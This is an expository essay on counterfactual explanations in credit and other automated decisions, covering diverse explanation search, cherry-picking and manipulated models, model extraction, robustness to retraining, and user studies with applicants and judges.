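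None of the four includes an unnecessary change, since clearing the debt alone is not enough. If she doesn't borrow more, earn less or change jobs, every other combination that is only just enough is a weighted average of these four. For example, earning £10,000 more and staying two more years is two-thirds of the first row plus one-third of the second.

She was 1.2 points short, and nothing in the formula determines which feature should have supplied the missing points, so none of the four explanations is "the" reason for the refusal. Dandl and Molnar describe explanations that change different features as contradicting each other, and compare them to the conflicting accounts of a samurai's death in the film *Rashomon*. Unlike the accounts in the film, the four explanations can all be true, because each describes a different altered application. They would conflict only if the lender presented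 each as the only way to get the loan.

### Ten counterfactuals for one borrower

In an example from Dandl and Molnar, a model gives a 58-year-old woman a 24.2% chance of being a good credit risk, and the method finds ten counterfactuals for her. All ten shorten her 48-month loan by 20 to 25 months. Seven give her a skilled job, seven make her younger, and four change her sex to male. None of the ten is better than another on every criterion, so the method doesn't choose among them.

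The shorter loan is the most useful change for the woman, since she could ask for one. But repaying over 24 months would roughly double her monthly payments, and every counterfactual also includes at least one other change. The three that change only the loan and her job could serve as advice, unlike those that change her sex or age.

An auditor would be most interested in the four counterfactuals that change her sex. Dandl and Molnar conclude from them that the model has a gender bias. They are good grounds for suspicion, but each also makes her younger and shortens the loan. One makes her a man, 30 years younger, with a skilled job and a loan 24 months shorter, but the job and the shorter loan are enough by themselves, so the change of sex is clearly unnecessary. For the other three, the auditor could change only her sex back and run the model again. If the prediction fell below 50%, the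 model would be treating a woman worse than an otherwise identical man.

The changes in age are easy to misread. Four of the ten counterfactuals give her a skilled job and a loan 24 months shorter, and differ only in her age:

| Years younger | Predicted chance of being a good risk | Gap to nearest real case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.5% | 0.029 |
| 1 | 52.2% | 0.027 |
| 3 | 51.5% | 0.024 |
| 6 | 50.5% | 0.018 |

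Being younger slightly lowers her chances here, but the search kept the younger versions because they are closer to real customers. Someone who saw only the last row would probably conclude that her age had lowered her chances.

Mothilal and colleagues give a clearer example of bias. Their model predicted that a Black woman over 45, charged with a felony and with ten prior offences, would reoffend. One counterfactual changed only her race, to white, so the prediction depended on race. Another, which reduced the charge to a misdemeanour and the prior offences to nine, is equally valid but doesn't reveal this dependence.

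### Building diversity into the search

Repeating a search from different starting points can produce several counterfactuals, but they are often nearly identical. DiCE, the method of Mothilal and colleagues, instead searches for k counterfactuals c₁, ..., cₖ at the same time and minimises

(1/k) Σᵢ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first term is the hinge loss described earlier, which pushes each counterfactual past the decision threshold. The second is the average distance from the original input x. The third rewards diversity. K is a table, or matrix, that compares every pair of counterfactuals:

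Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ))

An entry of K is 1 for two identical counterfactuals and approaches 0 as they move apart. The determinant, det(K), is 0 if any two counterfactuals are identical and close to 1 if all are far apart. With two counterfactuals, the determinant equals 1 − K₁₂².

Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1 after trying various values. With these settings and the scaled Manhattan distance, two possible pairs for the loan applicant compare as follows:

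| Pair | Average distance from her application | Distance from each other | det(K) | 0.5 × average distance − det(K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £15,000 more; £16,000 more | 1.55 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| £15,000 more; six more years | 1.75 | 3.5 | 0.95 | −0.08 |

The hinge loss is almost the same for both pairs, so DiCE ranks the second higher, even though its counterfactuals are further from her application on average.

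Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on data about income, reoffending and two kinds of loans, generating up to ten counterfactuals for each of 500 people per dataset. Nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and different from one another. On the reoffending data, most of the ten counterfactuals from the next best method were duplicates or invalid. On data from Lending Club, the numerical features of DiCE's counterfactuals differed from one another up to eleven times as much as those of other methods. DiCE's counterfactuals were also further from the original inputs, as expected.

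Mothilal and colleagues also tested whether a set of counterfactuals helps someone predict the model's other decisions. Instead of a person, they used a simple rule that gives each new case the same decision as the most similar example. With four counterfactuals as examples from the income data, the rule had an F1 score of 0.44 for cases near the original input. This score combines the share of favourable decisions the rule found with the share of its favourable predictions that were right, and a perfect score is 1. LIME scored 0.19, although it used 5,000 samples. But on most datasets, counterfactuals found without the diversity term did about as well as DiCE's. The benefit therefore came mainly from having several examples, and the researchers suggest that two may be enough.

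The better argument for diversity is that it gives people a choice. An applicant who can't get a raise gains nothing from a second explanation that requires a salary of £16,000 instead of £15,000, but she might be able to act on one that involves clearing her debt and staying in her job for two more years. Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that a longer list of explanations also makes choosing harder.

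### The lender's choice

A lender that sends an applicant only one of several valid explanations chooses among them for her, even though the explanation is meant to support her autonomy. The autonomy paradox that Barocas and colleagues describe arises from this conflict.

The choice also gives the lender power it can use for its own benefit. Barocas and colleagues point out that a loan decision includes an interest rate, and a lender could explain how to qualify for whichever rate earns it the most. Suppose the invented lender charges 12% interest at a score of 0 and 8% at a score of 0.4. The applicant needs an income of £45,000 for the more expensive loan and £50,000 for the cheaper one. If the lender mentions only £45,000, it tells the truth, but she doesn't find out that another £5,000 of income would cut her interest by a third.

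A lender can also use its choice of explanation to hide discrimination. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender, Bob, who tells a refused applicant, Alice, that she needed €10,000 more income and two more years of work. Another counterfactual changed only her gender. Bob had said he preferred explanations with fewer changes, so by his own standard he should have given her that one.

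Under one definition, an explanation is cherry-picked if it is not the one ranked highest by the provider's own procedure, which consists of its models, search methods and ranking criterion. This assumes that the provider settles on a sound procedure before seeing the results, but a dishonest provider can choose the ranking criterion afterwards. In one example, a lender has five possible counterfactuals for a woman. Ranking by the number of changed features favours one that raises her income by €3,000 and changes her sex to male. Ranking by Euclidean distance, with the features rescaled, favours one that raises her income by €1,000, gives her a permanent job and makes her a year older. Both criteria are common, so the lender could defend either.

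Hinns and colleagues found that auditors could rarely detect cherry-picking, even with full access to the procedure. Even without cherry-picking, explanations differ in distance, plausibility and sparsity depending on the method and its settings, and these differences are often larger than those cherry-picking causes.

### Models trained to mislead

A dishonest lender could also build the deception into the model. Gradient search can stop at a local minimum, far from the closest counterfactual. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) exploited this in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*. They trained neural networks so that a search starting from an ordinary application ended at a distant counterfactual, but ended at a much closer one if they first altered the application slightly, by a fixed amount δ. In one illustration, δ changes a man's age by half a year.

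The lender would add δ only for the group it wanted to favour. An auditor who ran the search on unaltered applications would find that both groups needed similar changes. Slack and colleagues trained each network to make accurate predictions, keep the two groups' average distances equal and make the distance after adding δ as short as possible. They also kept δ small.

One of their two datasets described communities in the United States, and the networks predicted which had violent crime. The protected group consisted of mostly Black communities. The table shows the average distance to the counterfactual for communities with an unfavourable prediction, and the accuracy of each manipulated network. An ordinary network was 81.2% accurate.

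| Search method | Protected group | Others | Others, with δ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 | 80.9% |
| The same, with a sparsity penalty | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 | 77.9% |
| Prototypes | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 | 79.2% |
| DiCE | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 | 81.1% |

With Wachter and colleagues' method, the two groups looked almost identical, but adding δ gave the favoured group counterfactuals 20 times closer. The disparity was less well hidden with DiCE, where the groups already differed by 7 before δ was added. On German credit data, with women as the protected group, adding δ cut the distance only by about half. Slack and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to the number of features the search could change, which was 99 in the communities data and 7 in the credit data.

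The manipulation works best when the search starts from the original input. When the search started from random values, as Wachter and colleagues had proposed, the advantage fell from 20 times to 4.3 times. When Slack and colleagues added random noise to the input before searching, it fell to 1.2 times, but the network's accuracy also dropped to 75.3%. Smaller networks and searches over fewer features were also harder to manipulate. A solver that guarantees the closest counterfactual would prevent this manipulation because it would find the close counterfactual without needing δ, though it might be slow on a large network.

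### How explanations reveal the model

A lender could avoid some of these problems by giving people more explanations, but Barocas and colleagues warn that enough explanations may reveal the model. Three are enough to reveal the invented lender's rule if the applicant knows that it is linear. Earning £15,000 more has the same effect as staying six more years, so each year is worth £2,500 of income. Clearing her £8,000 debt reduces the extra income she needs by £10,000, so each £1,000 of debt requires £1,250 more income. Together with the £45,000 she needs now, these figures give her the lender's exact decision boundary, so she can predict its decision on any application.

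Copying a neural network takes more explanations, but not an enormous number. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) copied networks trained on data about income, reoffending and credit card defaults. For each query, they submitted a person's details and received the network's decision and a counterfactual. They trained their own network on these results. With 250 queries, the copies made the same decision as the original in at least about 90% of test cases. With 1,000, they agreed in about 94% of cases for income, 93% for reoffending and 98% for credit card defaults. Knowing the original's number of layers and neurons made little difference.

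Counterfactuals help because they show where the decision changes, and because each refusal comes with an approval, so the copy learns from equal numbers of both. Aïvodji and colleagues also trained copies on decisions alone, and on the income data such a copy agreed with the original in only 81% of cases after 8,059 queries. This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of counterfactuals, because the copy's training had apparently gone badly. Its accuracy was 76%, roughly what always predicting the more common class would give on that dataset.

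The main experiments also assumed that the attacker had realistic data to submit. When the attacker submitted randomly generated people instead, agreement on the income data was about 84% to 86% after 1,000 queries. Diverse counterfactuals help applicants, but receiving several per query also made the attacker's copies of the model better.

Companies have few good defences against someone copying their model. They can embed a watermark, a hidden pattern that reappears in copies, but a watermark won't expose a thief who uses the copy only internally. They can look for suspicious queries, but a few hundred ordinary-looking ones are hard to spot, especially if they come from several accounts. The risk is much smaller for a lender that sends one letter to each real applicant than for one that answers unlimited queries online.

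### Sets of explanations, interactive tools and audits

Sending all four explanations would let the loan applicant choose the one that suits her, but it would also reveal the invented lender's simple rule. Interactive tools go further by letting people try their own changes. Barocas and colleagues mention the credit score simulator of Credit Karma, an American personal finance company. They suggest giving users of such tools several different counterfactuals to start from, so that they don't give up after trying a few small changes to their own application.

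Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, propose letting people test their own counterfactuals a limited number of times. They worry that a single explanation often gives people too little information to demand that a company revoke its decision. Suppose the loan applicant has been in her job for eight years, but the lender's file says two. The explanation that she needed £45,000 doesn't mention her time in the job, so it doesn't expose the error. If she could test her real details, she would see that the lender should have approved her. None of the ten counterfactuals changes only the 58-year-old woman's sex, but she could test that change herself.

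Limiting the number of tests also makes copying the model harder. Working out the invented lender's whole rule takes three points on its boundary, and finding each point takes about ten tests. Five tests would be enough to check a suspected error or the effect of one feature, but not to reconstruct the rule. Applicants could still pool their results, so the limit protects a complex model better than a simple one.

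Outside auditors can inspect a model without making it public. Because cherry-picking is hard to detect afterwards, Hinns and colleagues recommend focusing on standard, reproducible procedures that limit the provider's choices in advance. For example, a lender could have to register its search method, distance measure and random seed before it explains any decisions. Barocas and colleagues want companies at least to disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's best interest, which would prevent a lender from choosing the explanation that earns it the most.

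Auditors have reason to be less open about their own methods. Slack and colleagues trained each network against a particular search method. They note that regulators often publish their tests, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does. A lender that knew how an auditor would search could prepare its model for that search. An auditor could make this harder by using several search methods and varying where each search starts.

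## When the model changes after the advice is given

The refused applicant may need months or years to raise her income to £45,000, and lenders regularly retrain their models on new data. Suppose she reaches £45,000 after nine months but still has only two completed years in her job, and the lender has changed the constant in its formula from 3.2 to 3.4. Her score is now 3.6 − 0.8 + 0.4 − 3.4 = −0.2, so the lender refuses her again, although she did what the explanation suggested. The new formula requires an income of £47,500, so she would have needed a margin of £2,500 above the original target to be approved.

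Advice could also account for when the person will reapply. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni and colleagues (2025) ask how someone refused a loan now could be approved two periods later, and model how the applicant's features change over time. If the invented lender raised its constant by 0.2 every year, £45,000 would remain exactly enough for an applicant who stayed in her job, because she would also gain 0.2 a year, but not for one who changed jobs.

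### Planning for the worst model

A counterfactual is robust if it stays valid when the model or the input changes slightly. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed a method called ROAR, which looks for a change that would survive the least favourable model in a set Δ of possible updates:

minimise over x′: max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f_{w+δ}(x′), 1) + λ c(x, x′)

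Here w is the model's current weights, δ is a shift in them, and ℓ is the penalty when the shifted model's prediction falls short of approval. The function c measures the difficulty of the change, usually as a distance, and λ now multiplies c instead of the prediction error. The set Δ can limit the shift in each weight to a fixed range or limit the size of the whole shift.

ROAR's search alternates between finding the model shift under which the current candidate does worst and adjusting the candidate to do better under that shift. Developers use a similar procedure to make models robust to adversarial examples, but they look for the worst change to the input rather than to the model. For non-linear models, ROAR first uses LIME to fit a linear approximation of the model near the applicant.

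Suppose the invented lender expects its constant to stay between 3.0 and 3.4 and its income weight between 0.075 and 0.085. The worst combination for the applicant is a constant of 3.4 and a weight of 0.075. She would then need an income of 3.8 / 0.075, or about £50,670. That is £5,670 more than she needs today, and she won't need the extra income if the model never changes.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on three kinds of change: corrected coding errors in a dataset of German credit applicants, changes over time in small business loans, and differences between students at two schools. In each case they generated advice with a model trained on one set of data and checked it against a model trained on the other. The table compares ROAR with Wachter and colleagues' method, using Manhattan distance.

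| Data | Model | Wachter: distance | Still valid | ROAR: distance | Still valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Logistic regression | 1.02 | 54% | 3.13 | 94% |
| German credit | Neural network | 0.55 | 47% | 1.83 | 72% |
| Business loans | Logistic regression | 3.57 | 31% | 3.14 | 98% |
| Business loans | Neural network | 3.78 | 52% | 4.90 | 97% |
| Students | Logistic regression | 8.37 | 29% | 10.88 | 67% |
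| Students | Neural network | 10.09 | 48% | 21.05 | 97% |

Ordinary counterfactuals failed about half the time or more. Upadhyay and colleagues write that ROAR is robust without substantially increasing the distance, but on the German data the distance tripled. ROAR made the smaller change in only one row, where Wachter and colleagues' search had stopped well short of the best answer, since Ustun and colleagues' method found changes of only 1.50 (of which 16% stayed valid). Upadhyay and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the extra distance, but it is very loose, because at 95% confidence one of its terms alone is about 1.2 times the greatest possible distance between two inputs.

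Later researchers found ROAR's advice hard to carry out. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) studies people who follow advice imperfectly, such as an applicant who aims for £45,000 and reaches £44,000. ROAR's margins also protected against such errors, but the changes it recommended were up to 30 times as large as those from the paper's own method, and they involved at least half the features. For one neural network, the average change was larger than the distance between the two most dissimilar people in the data. Ahmed and colleagues also report that ROAR often changed all seven features of the COMPAS data. Part of the excess may arise because ROAR's search does not always find the best solution to its own formula. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) seeks optimal solutions to the same problem.

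### Equally accurate models

A model can change even if the data stay the same. Neural networks start training from random weights, and two networks with similar accuracy may disagree about particular people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) reports that when only the starting weights differed, 59% of the closest counterfactuals for German credit applicants stayed valid. Their average Manhattan distance was 1.42. The ROAR method raised validity to 96% at a distance of 7.63, and the paper's own method, T-Rex, reached 98% at 4.81.

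Suppose the invented lender has a second model that is just as accurate as the first:

score = 0.04 × income − 0.10 × debt + 0.40 × years in job − 2.4

The refused applicant scores −1.2 under both models. With an income of £45,000, she would score 0 under the first but −0.6 under the second. Earning £10,000 more than she does now and staying two more years would bring her to exactly 0 under both. The scaled Manhattan distance for this change is 1.67, slightly more than the 1.5 for raising her income alone, but the advice doesn't depend on which model the lender picks.

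Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, looks for such shared solutions in a set H of competing models, subject to a limit on what the person can spend:

minimise over x′: max over h in H of ℓ(h(x′), 1), subject to c(x, x′) ≤ budget

Unlike ROAR, this approach doesn't require the competing models to have similar weights, so H can contain both a neural network and a decision tree. But there may be no change within the budget that works for every model, as happens for the loan applicant with a budget of 1.5. In other cases, no budget is large enough because the models' approval regions don't overlap.

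Jabbari's algorithm, ORPM, treats the problem as a game. One side proposes the change that does best against a weighted mix of the models. The other side then moves weight to the models under which that change does worst, and the two steps repeat. For a loss between 0 and 1, n models and T rounds, Jabbari proves that the outcome is within 2√(ln n / T) of the best possible, plus any error in finding the proposals. With ten models, it takes about 920 rounds to reduce this gap to 0.1, although in the experiments the advice often worked well after fewer rounds. For problems that are not convex, the guarantee covers only a random pick from all the proposals, so the single proposal an applicant receives may do worse.

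In tests on one artificial and five real datasets, larger budgets generally made more of the advice valid, while requiring approval from more diverse models could reduce validity substantially. A lender that wants robust advice therefore has to decide which models it might use next. If it includes too many, it may have no advice to offer some applicants.

### A test on corrected credit data

Ahmed and colleagues' benchmark includes a test of future validity for methods designed to be robust. Like Upadhyay and colleagues, they generated advice with models trained on the original German credit data and checked it against models trained on the corrected version, known as South German Credit. These are the results for neural networks:

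| Method | Valid at first | Valid after the change | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARR | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5 |
| RBR | 1.00 | 0.76 | 170 |
| TReX | 1.00 | 0.70 | 46 |
| CVAS | 0.92 | 0.70 | 19 |
| ROAR | 0.90 | 0.68 | 141 |
| APAS | 0.92 | 0.42 | 15 |
| PROBE | 0.60 | 0.34 | 580 |

ROAR's 0.68 is close to the 0.72 that Upadhyay and colleagues found. TReX did much worse than the 98% reported for T-Rex when only the starting weights changed, so a method that withstands one kind of change may not withstand another. Results were much better on linear models. All six methods tested on them began with a validity of 1.00, and most kept at least 0.98, though one fell to 0.76.

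*Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari, 2024) introduces LARR, which combines protection against the worst case with a forecast of the future model. A setting between 0 and 1 determines the balance, and Ahmed and colleagues set it to 0.5. LARR's perfect result may not carry over to other data, since on the COMPAS neural network it produced no valid counterfactuals, even for the unchanged model. The test also involves a single correction to a small dataset, whereas a real lender's data change for many reasons at once.

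### When the advice itself changes the model

None of these methods accounts for the advice itself changing the model. If many people follow the advice, their later applications become training data. Suppose again that time in the job is only a sign of steady character, and that hundreds of applicants follow the lender's advice to stay six more years. Long service then becomes a weaker predictor of repayment, and retraining might cut its weight from 0.20 to 0.05. If the rest of the formula stayed the same, an applicant who had waited the six years would score −1.2, the same as at the start.

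König and colleagues call a recourse method performatively valid if the retrained model still accepts everyone the original would have accepted, however much of the new data comes from people who followed the advice. They prove that, without hidden common causes, only two things can make a method invalid in this sense. The advice may change a feature that is an effect of the outcome and not a cause, as in the example of time in the job, or such a feature may influence who receives advice and what they are advised to do.

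The second problem can affect even advice that improves people's qualifications. In their example, an employer considers applicants' degrees and GitHub activity. All graduates are active on GitHub, and 55% of them are qualified. The employer rejects people who have neither a degree nor any activity, and advises them to get a degree. This helps some of them, but as a group they work less independently, and only 18% are qualified afterwards. Their degrees and GitHub activity look the same as those of other graduates. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, the qualified share among all graduates falls to 43%. Because this is below the employer's 50% threshold, the new model rejects every graduate, including those who had degrees before the advice was given.

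König and colleagues show that this cannot happen under certain assumptions, for instance if the features depend on each other linearly. They also compared methods on five artificial datasets and on college admissions data, where the model predicted first-year grades. On the admissions data, the acceptance rate among people who had followed ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse dropped by nearly 80% after retraining. For improvement-focused recourse, which recommends changing only causes of the outcome, acceptance rates stayed the same on all six datasets.

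The size of the drop depends partly on the study's design. König and colleagues made effects easier to change than causes, and had every rejected person follow the advice. If most applicants ignored a lender's advice, the shift would be much smaller. Still, the robust methods above offer little protection here, because they are designed for small changes to the model, and a feature may lose most of its weight once many people learn to manipulate it.

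### Limited places

Advice can fail even if the scoring formula never changes. Suppose the invented lender has money for 30 loans and 100 people apply. The top 30 all score above 0, so the lender sets the threshold at 0. It tells 20 of the others how to reach a score of exactly 0, and all 20 do. The original 30 still score higher, so none of the 20 gets a loan.

Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, proposes planning the advice for all applicants together. The lender chooses whom to advise and what score each should aim for, and minimises

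average cost − λ × share accepted

taking both averages over everyone it first refused. The calculation includes the rise in the threshold that the advice will cause. In Jabbari's experiments, a single target for everybody generally offered the better trade-off when the lender aimed for a low or medium acceptance rate among those people. Personal targets could achieve higher rates, but at a higher cost.

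Planning of this kind can stop people from making efforts that were bound to fail. It can't create more places, so each newly successful applicant displaces someone else. It also leaves some people without advice even though they could have reached the original threshold, and a lender would have to justify that choice to them.

### Should a lender honour its advice?

Upadhyay and colleagues consider it "absolutely critical" that a bank can honour the recourse it gives and approve anyone who carries it out. If the bank doesn't, the applicant bears the loss. She may have worked longer hours for a year or turned down a job she preferred. The bank decides when to retrain and knows far more about how its model might change, so it is better placed to carry the risk. A binding promise would also give the bank a reason to advise only changes that improve people's qualifications, as König and colleagues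 recommend, because it would have to lend to anyone who followed the advice.

But the new model may be right. If the lender raised its constant because too many borrowers with scores just above 0 had defaulted, a loan at £45,000 could harm both the applicant and the lender. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2024), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, compared a classifier's expected errors with and without recourse and found that offering it does harm overall in many plausible situations. Ordinary counterfactuals take people to the decision boundary, where it is least certain who will repay. If the number of loans is fixed, honouring old advice can also mean turning away somebody with a higher score. A lender that feared being bound by its advice might give none, or might ask for £50,670 to be safe, which would discourage people who could have managed £45,000.

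These objections are much stronger against an open-ended promise than against a limited one. The lender could guarantee approval at £45,000 for one year, provided the applicant's debt hasn't risen and she hasn't changed jobs. If the constant then moved to 3.4, the guarantee would oblige the lender to accept some people with scores between −0.2 and 0, who are only slightly riskier than those it accepts anyway. A large correction would make the guarantee more expensive, and a lender that discovered a serious error might have good reason to withdraw it. It could then at least write to tell everyone still working towards the old figure before they reapply.

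## How people understand and use counterfactual explanations

A lender's promise to honour its advice does little to help an applicant who misunderstands that advice. Supporters of counterfactual explanations expect people to understand them easily, because people explain things to each other in much the same way. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, summarise the psychological research behind this view. Everyday explanations are typically contrastive, meaning they explain why one thing happened instead of another. The refused applicant wants to know why the lender turned her down instead of approving her, and the £45,000 figure answers that question. People also spontaneously imagine alternatives to past events, especially after bad or unexpected outcomes, and according to one theory, this helps them decide what to do next time.

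Other findings are less favorable to counterfactual explanations. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites evidence that people who reflect on an imagined bad event produce twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual ones. Counterfactuals also take more effort to understand, because the reader has to keep both the real and the imagined situation in mind.

People supposedly also prefer short explanations, which is one reason developers try to change few features. According to *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021), this belief rests mostly on intuition. In the first direct tests, people rated counterfactuals that changed two or three features much more highly than those that changed one. The loan applicant might therefore prefer "clear your debt and earn £5,000 more" to "earn £15,000 more", although the second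 is shorter.

Experiments have measured at least four outcomes: whether the applicant is satisfied with her explanation, can predict the lender's other decisions, trusts the model only when it is right, and gets the loan. She could achieve one without the others. For example, she could reach £45,000 and get the loan without knowing that her debt counts against her.

### Predicting the model

Warren and colleagues tested 127 people recruited online. A simulated app predicted whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on units drunk, body weight, time spent drinking, gender, and whether the person's stomach was full or empty. For each of 40 cases, participants guessed the app's prediction and then saw the correct answer. One group also received a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of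 four. A second group received a causal explanation ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and a control group received only a description of the outcome. All three groups then judged 40 new cases without feedback.

Over both phases, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant. It amounts to about four more correct answers out of 80, on a task where guessing would give about 40. Part of the advantage may have come from extra information, since each counterfactual gave participants the app's output for a second, slightly different case.

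The type of feature also mattered. Between the two phases, participants improved on cases about categorical features (gender and stomach fullness) but not on cases about numerical ones (units, weight and time), whichever explanation they had received. Warren and colleagues suggest that this may be due to the number of possible values, since gender had two in their materials and drinking time had 60. Most search methods treat categorical and numerical features alike. All three features in the invented credit model are numerical, so its explanations may be harder to learn from.

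A newer experiment found no evidence that explanations help people predict a model's output. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of a model. Each person received either no explanation, feature importance scores, ordinary counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature. For the loan applicant, an interval counterfactual might be an income of £50,000 to £60,000 with a debt of up to £12,000, where every combination would get her approved. After seeing a series of houses with the model's predictions and any explanations, participants had to say what the model would predict for other houses, and no group did significantly better than the rest.

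### Getting a better result

Kuhl and colleagues studied whether people could use counterfactuals to improve their results in a game. Players fed a pack of aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a decision tree determined whether the pack grew or shrank. The amount of one plant determined growth, but only when players combined it with the right amount of either of two others. After every second round, players saw which choices would have worked better. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, and the other saw plausible ones, which here meant combinations from the model's training data.

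Among the 74 players whose data the researchers kept, those with the closest counterfactuals ended up with larger packs than those with plausible ones, although the researchers had expected the plausible ones to be more helpful. The difference was significant in the last two of the 12 rounds. The two groups gave similar ratings and were about equally good at naming the relevant plants. Players with the closest counterfactuals were not significantly better than chance at naming them, so they had apparently learned to feed the aliens without learning the rule.

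Kuhl and colleagues suggest that small changes felt more natural and were easier to process. The result may not carry over to loans, because applicants have some idea of what they could earn, whereas participants could not know what a realistic alien diet was. The experiment also lacked a control group that received no explanations, although the researchers report that closest counterfactuals worked better than no explanation in a separate study.

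The most direct test of counterfactuals as advice is *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025). Online participants acted as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed, choosing courses to improve a student's ratings in four skills before the student reapplied. The students were short of money and might lose their homes, so speed mattered, and participants earned a larger bonus for successful plans that took less time.

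A counterfactual showed one set of ratings that would have got the student accepted. The alternative, reason codes, ranked the three most important skills to improve. Neither took the course timetable into account. In some tasks, students could carry out the counterfactual in two semesters, the shortest possible time. In others it took three, although different courses would have got the student accepted in two.

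The three experiments each compared reason codes with another kind of explanation, using 100 to 102 people:

| Explanation | Accepted | Semesters, advice fits timetable | Semesters, advice doesn't fit | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 | 74% |
| Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 | 26% |
| Importance scores as bars | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 | 76% |
| Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 | 24% |
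| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 | 75% |
| Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 | 25% |

A single counterfactual did not significantly raise the acceptance rate, and it led to slower plans when it didn't fit the timetable. Most participants simply followed it. With reason codes, more of them looked for courses the student could finish in time.

Two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate by about 16 percentage points. They were faster than reason codes when one of the two fitted the timetable (an average of 2.13 semesters compared with 2.34). When neither fitted, they were slower, but the averages exclude failed plans, so quick plans that failed don't count against the reason codes. Whether the counterfactuals were better in that experiment depends on how much worse a second rejection is than an extra semester.

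### Satisfaction and trust

Upadhyay and colleagues report that about three quarters of their participants preferred counterfactuals to reason codes, even though a single counterfactual worked no better overall. People liked the specific numbers, they report. *ACTER* (2024) similarly reports that people rated the counterfactuals from its method, which explains the failures of systems trained by trial and error, as more useful and actionable than other explanations. However, the counterfactuals did not make people better at identifying or correcting the failures.

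In the drink-driving experiment, participants rated their satisfaction and trust on eight five-point items each. Average satisfaction was 27.8 with counterfactuals, 25.9 in the control group, which saw only a plain statement of the outcome, and 22.8 with causal explanations. Average trust was 26.2, 23.1 and 20.2, respectively. Counterfactuals scored significantly higher than causal explanations on both measures, but not significantly higher than the control.

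High trust in a model is desirable only if the model is reliable. Röber and colleagues measured behaviour instead of ratings by letting participants choose whether they or the model should price a house. Participants who saw interval counterfactuals chose the model significantly more often than those who saw no explanation. Ordinary counterfactuals had no significant effect, and neither did interval counterfactuals when three of the house's ten features were hidden. Relying on the model was usually sensible because participants' own estimates tended to be worse, but the experiment doesn't show whether explanations helped anyone notice when the model was wrong.

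The abstract of the house-price paper overstates the evidence by describing intervals as clearly superior. Intervals were the only kind of explanation that differed significantly from no explanation, but Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the three kinds. The interval group's estimates also came closer to the true prices when the model's prediction was on the screen. The researchers count this as understanding, although people could have done it by moving their estimates towards the prediction.

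Other studies of trust have had conflicting results. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated app for people with diabetes, in which contrastive rules made participants feel that they understood the system better. But participants became no better at predicting it, and tended to follow its advice even when the advice was wrong. Upadhyay and colleagues cite a study of clinical decisions in which counterfactuals reduced overreliance on a model compared with feature-based explanations.

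### Judges and hypothetical defendants

Professionals can misunderstand counterfactuals too. For *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight sitting judges in two US states. All worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants on their age, current charge and criminal history. Courts use the scores to recommend whether to release a defendant before trial, and on what conditions.

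The judges thought aloud as they decided synthetic cases based on real records. They first saw the recommendation alone. They then saw which single changes to the defendant's record would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient, and could revise their decision.

At first, all eight judges mistook the hypothetical changes for facts. One read a version with one missed court date instead of two and concluded that the defendant had missed only one. Several were confused to find changes in both directions, since a defendant couldn't have both a better and a worse record. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they generally ignored them and said they had to judge the actual defendant. The researchers gave the last four judges a live presentation on what counterfactuals were and how to use them. Nearly all of them could then explain the idea correctly, but the same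 pattern appeared.

One judge was a partial exception, saying that a large jump in the recommendation after a small change would raise doubts about the tool. Such a jump might also be a reason to ask the lawyers about a particular factor, such as an old missed court date.

A defendant could lose their freedom if a judge mistakes a hypothetical conviction for a real one. Ignoring the counterfactuals is easier to defend, because they contained no new facts about the defendant. But they did show how sensitive the tool was, and the researchers had hoped that judges would use this information to decide how much to rely on the recommendation. Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training was part of the problem. Judges often ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but not whether the defendant might have had a different past.

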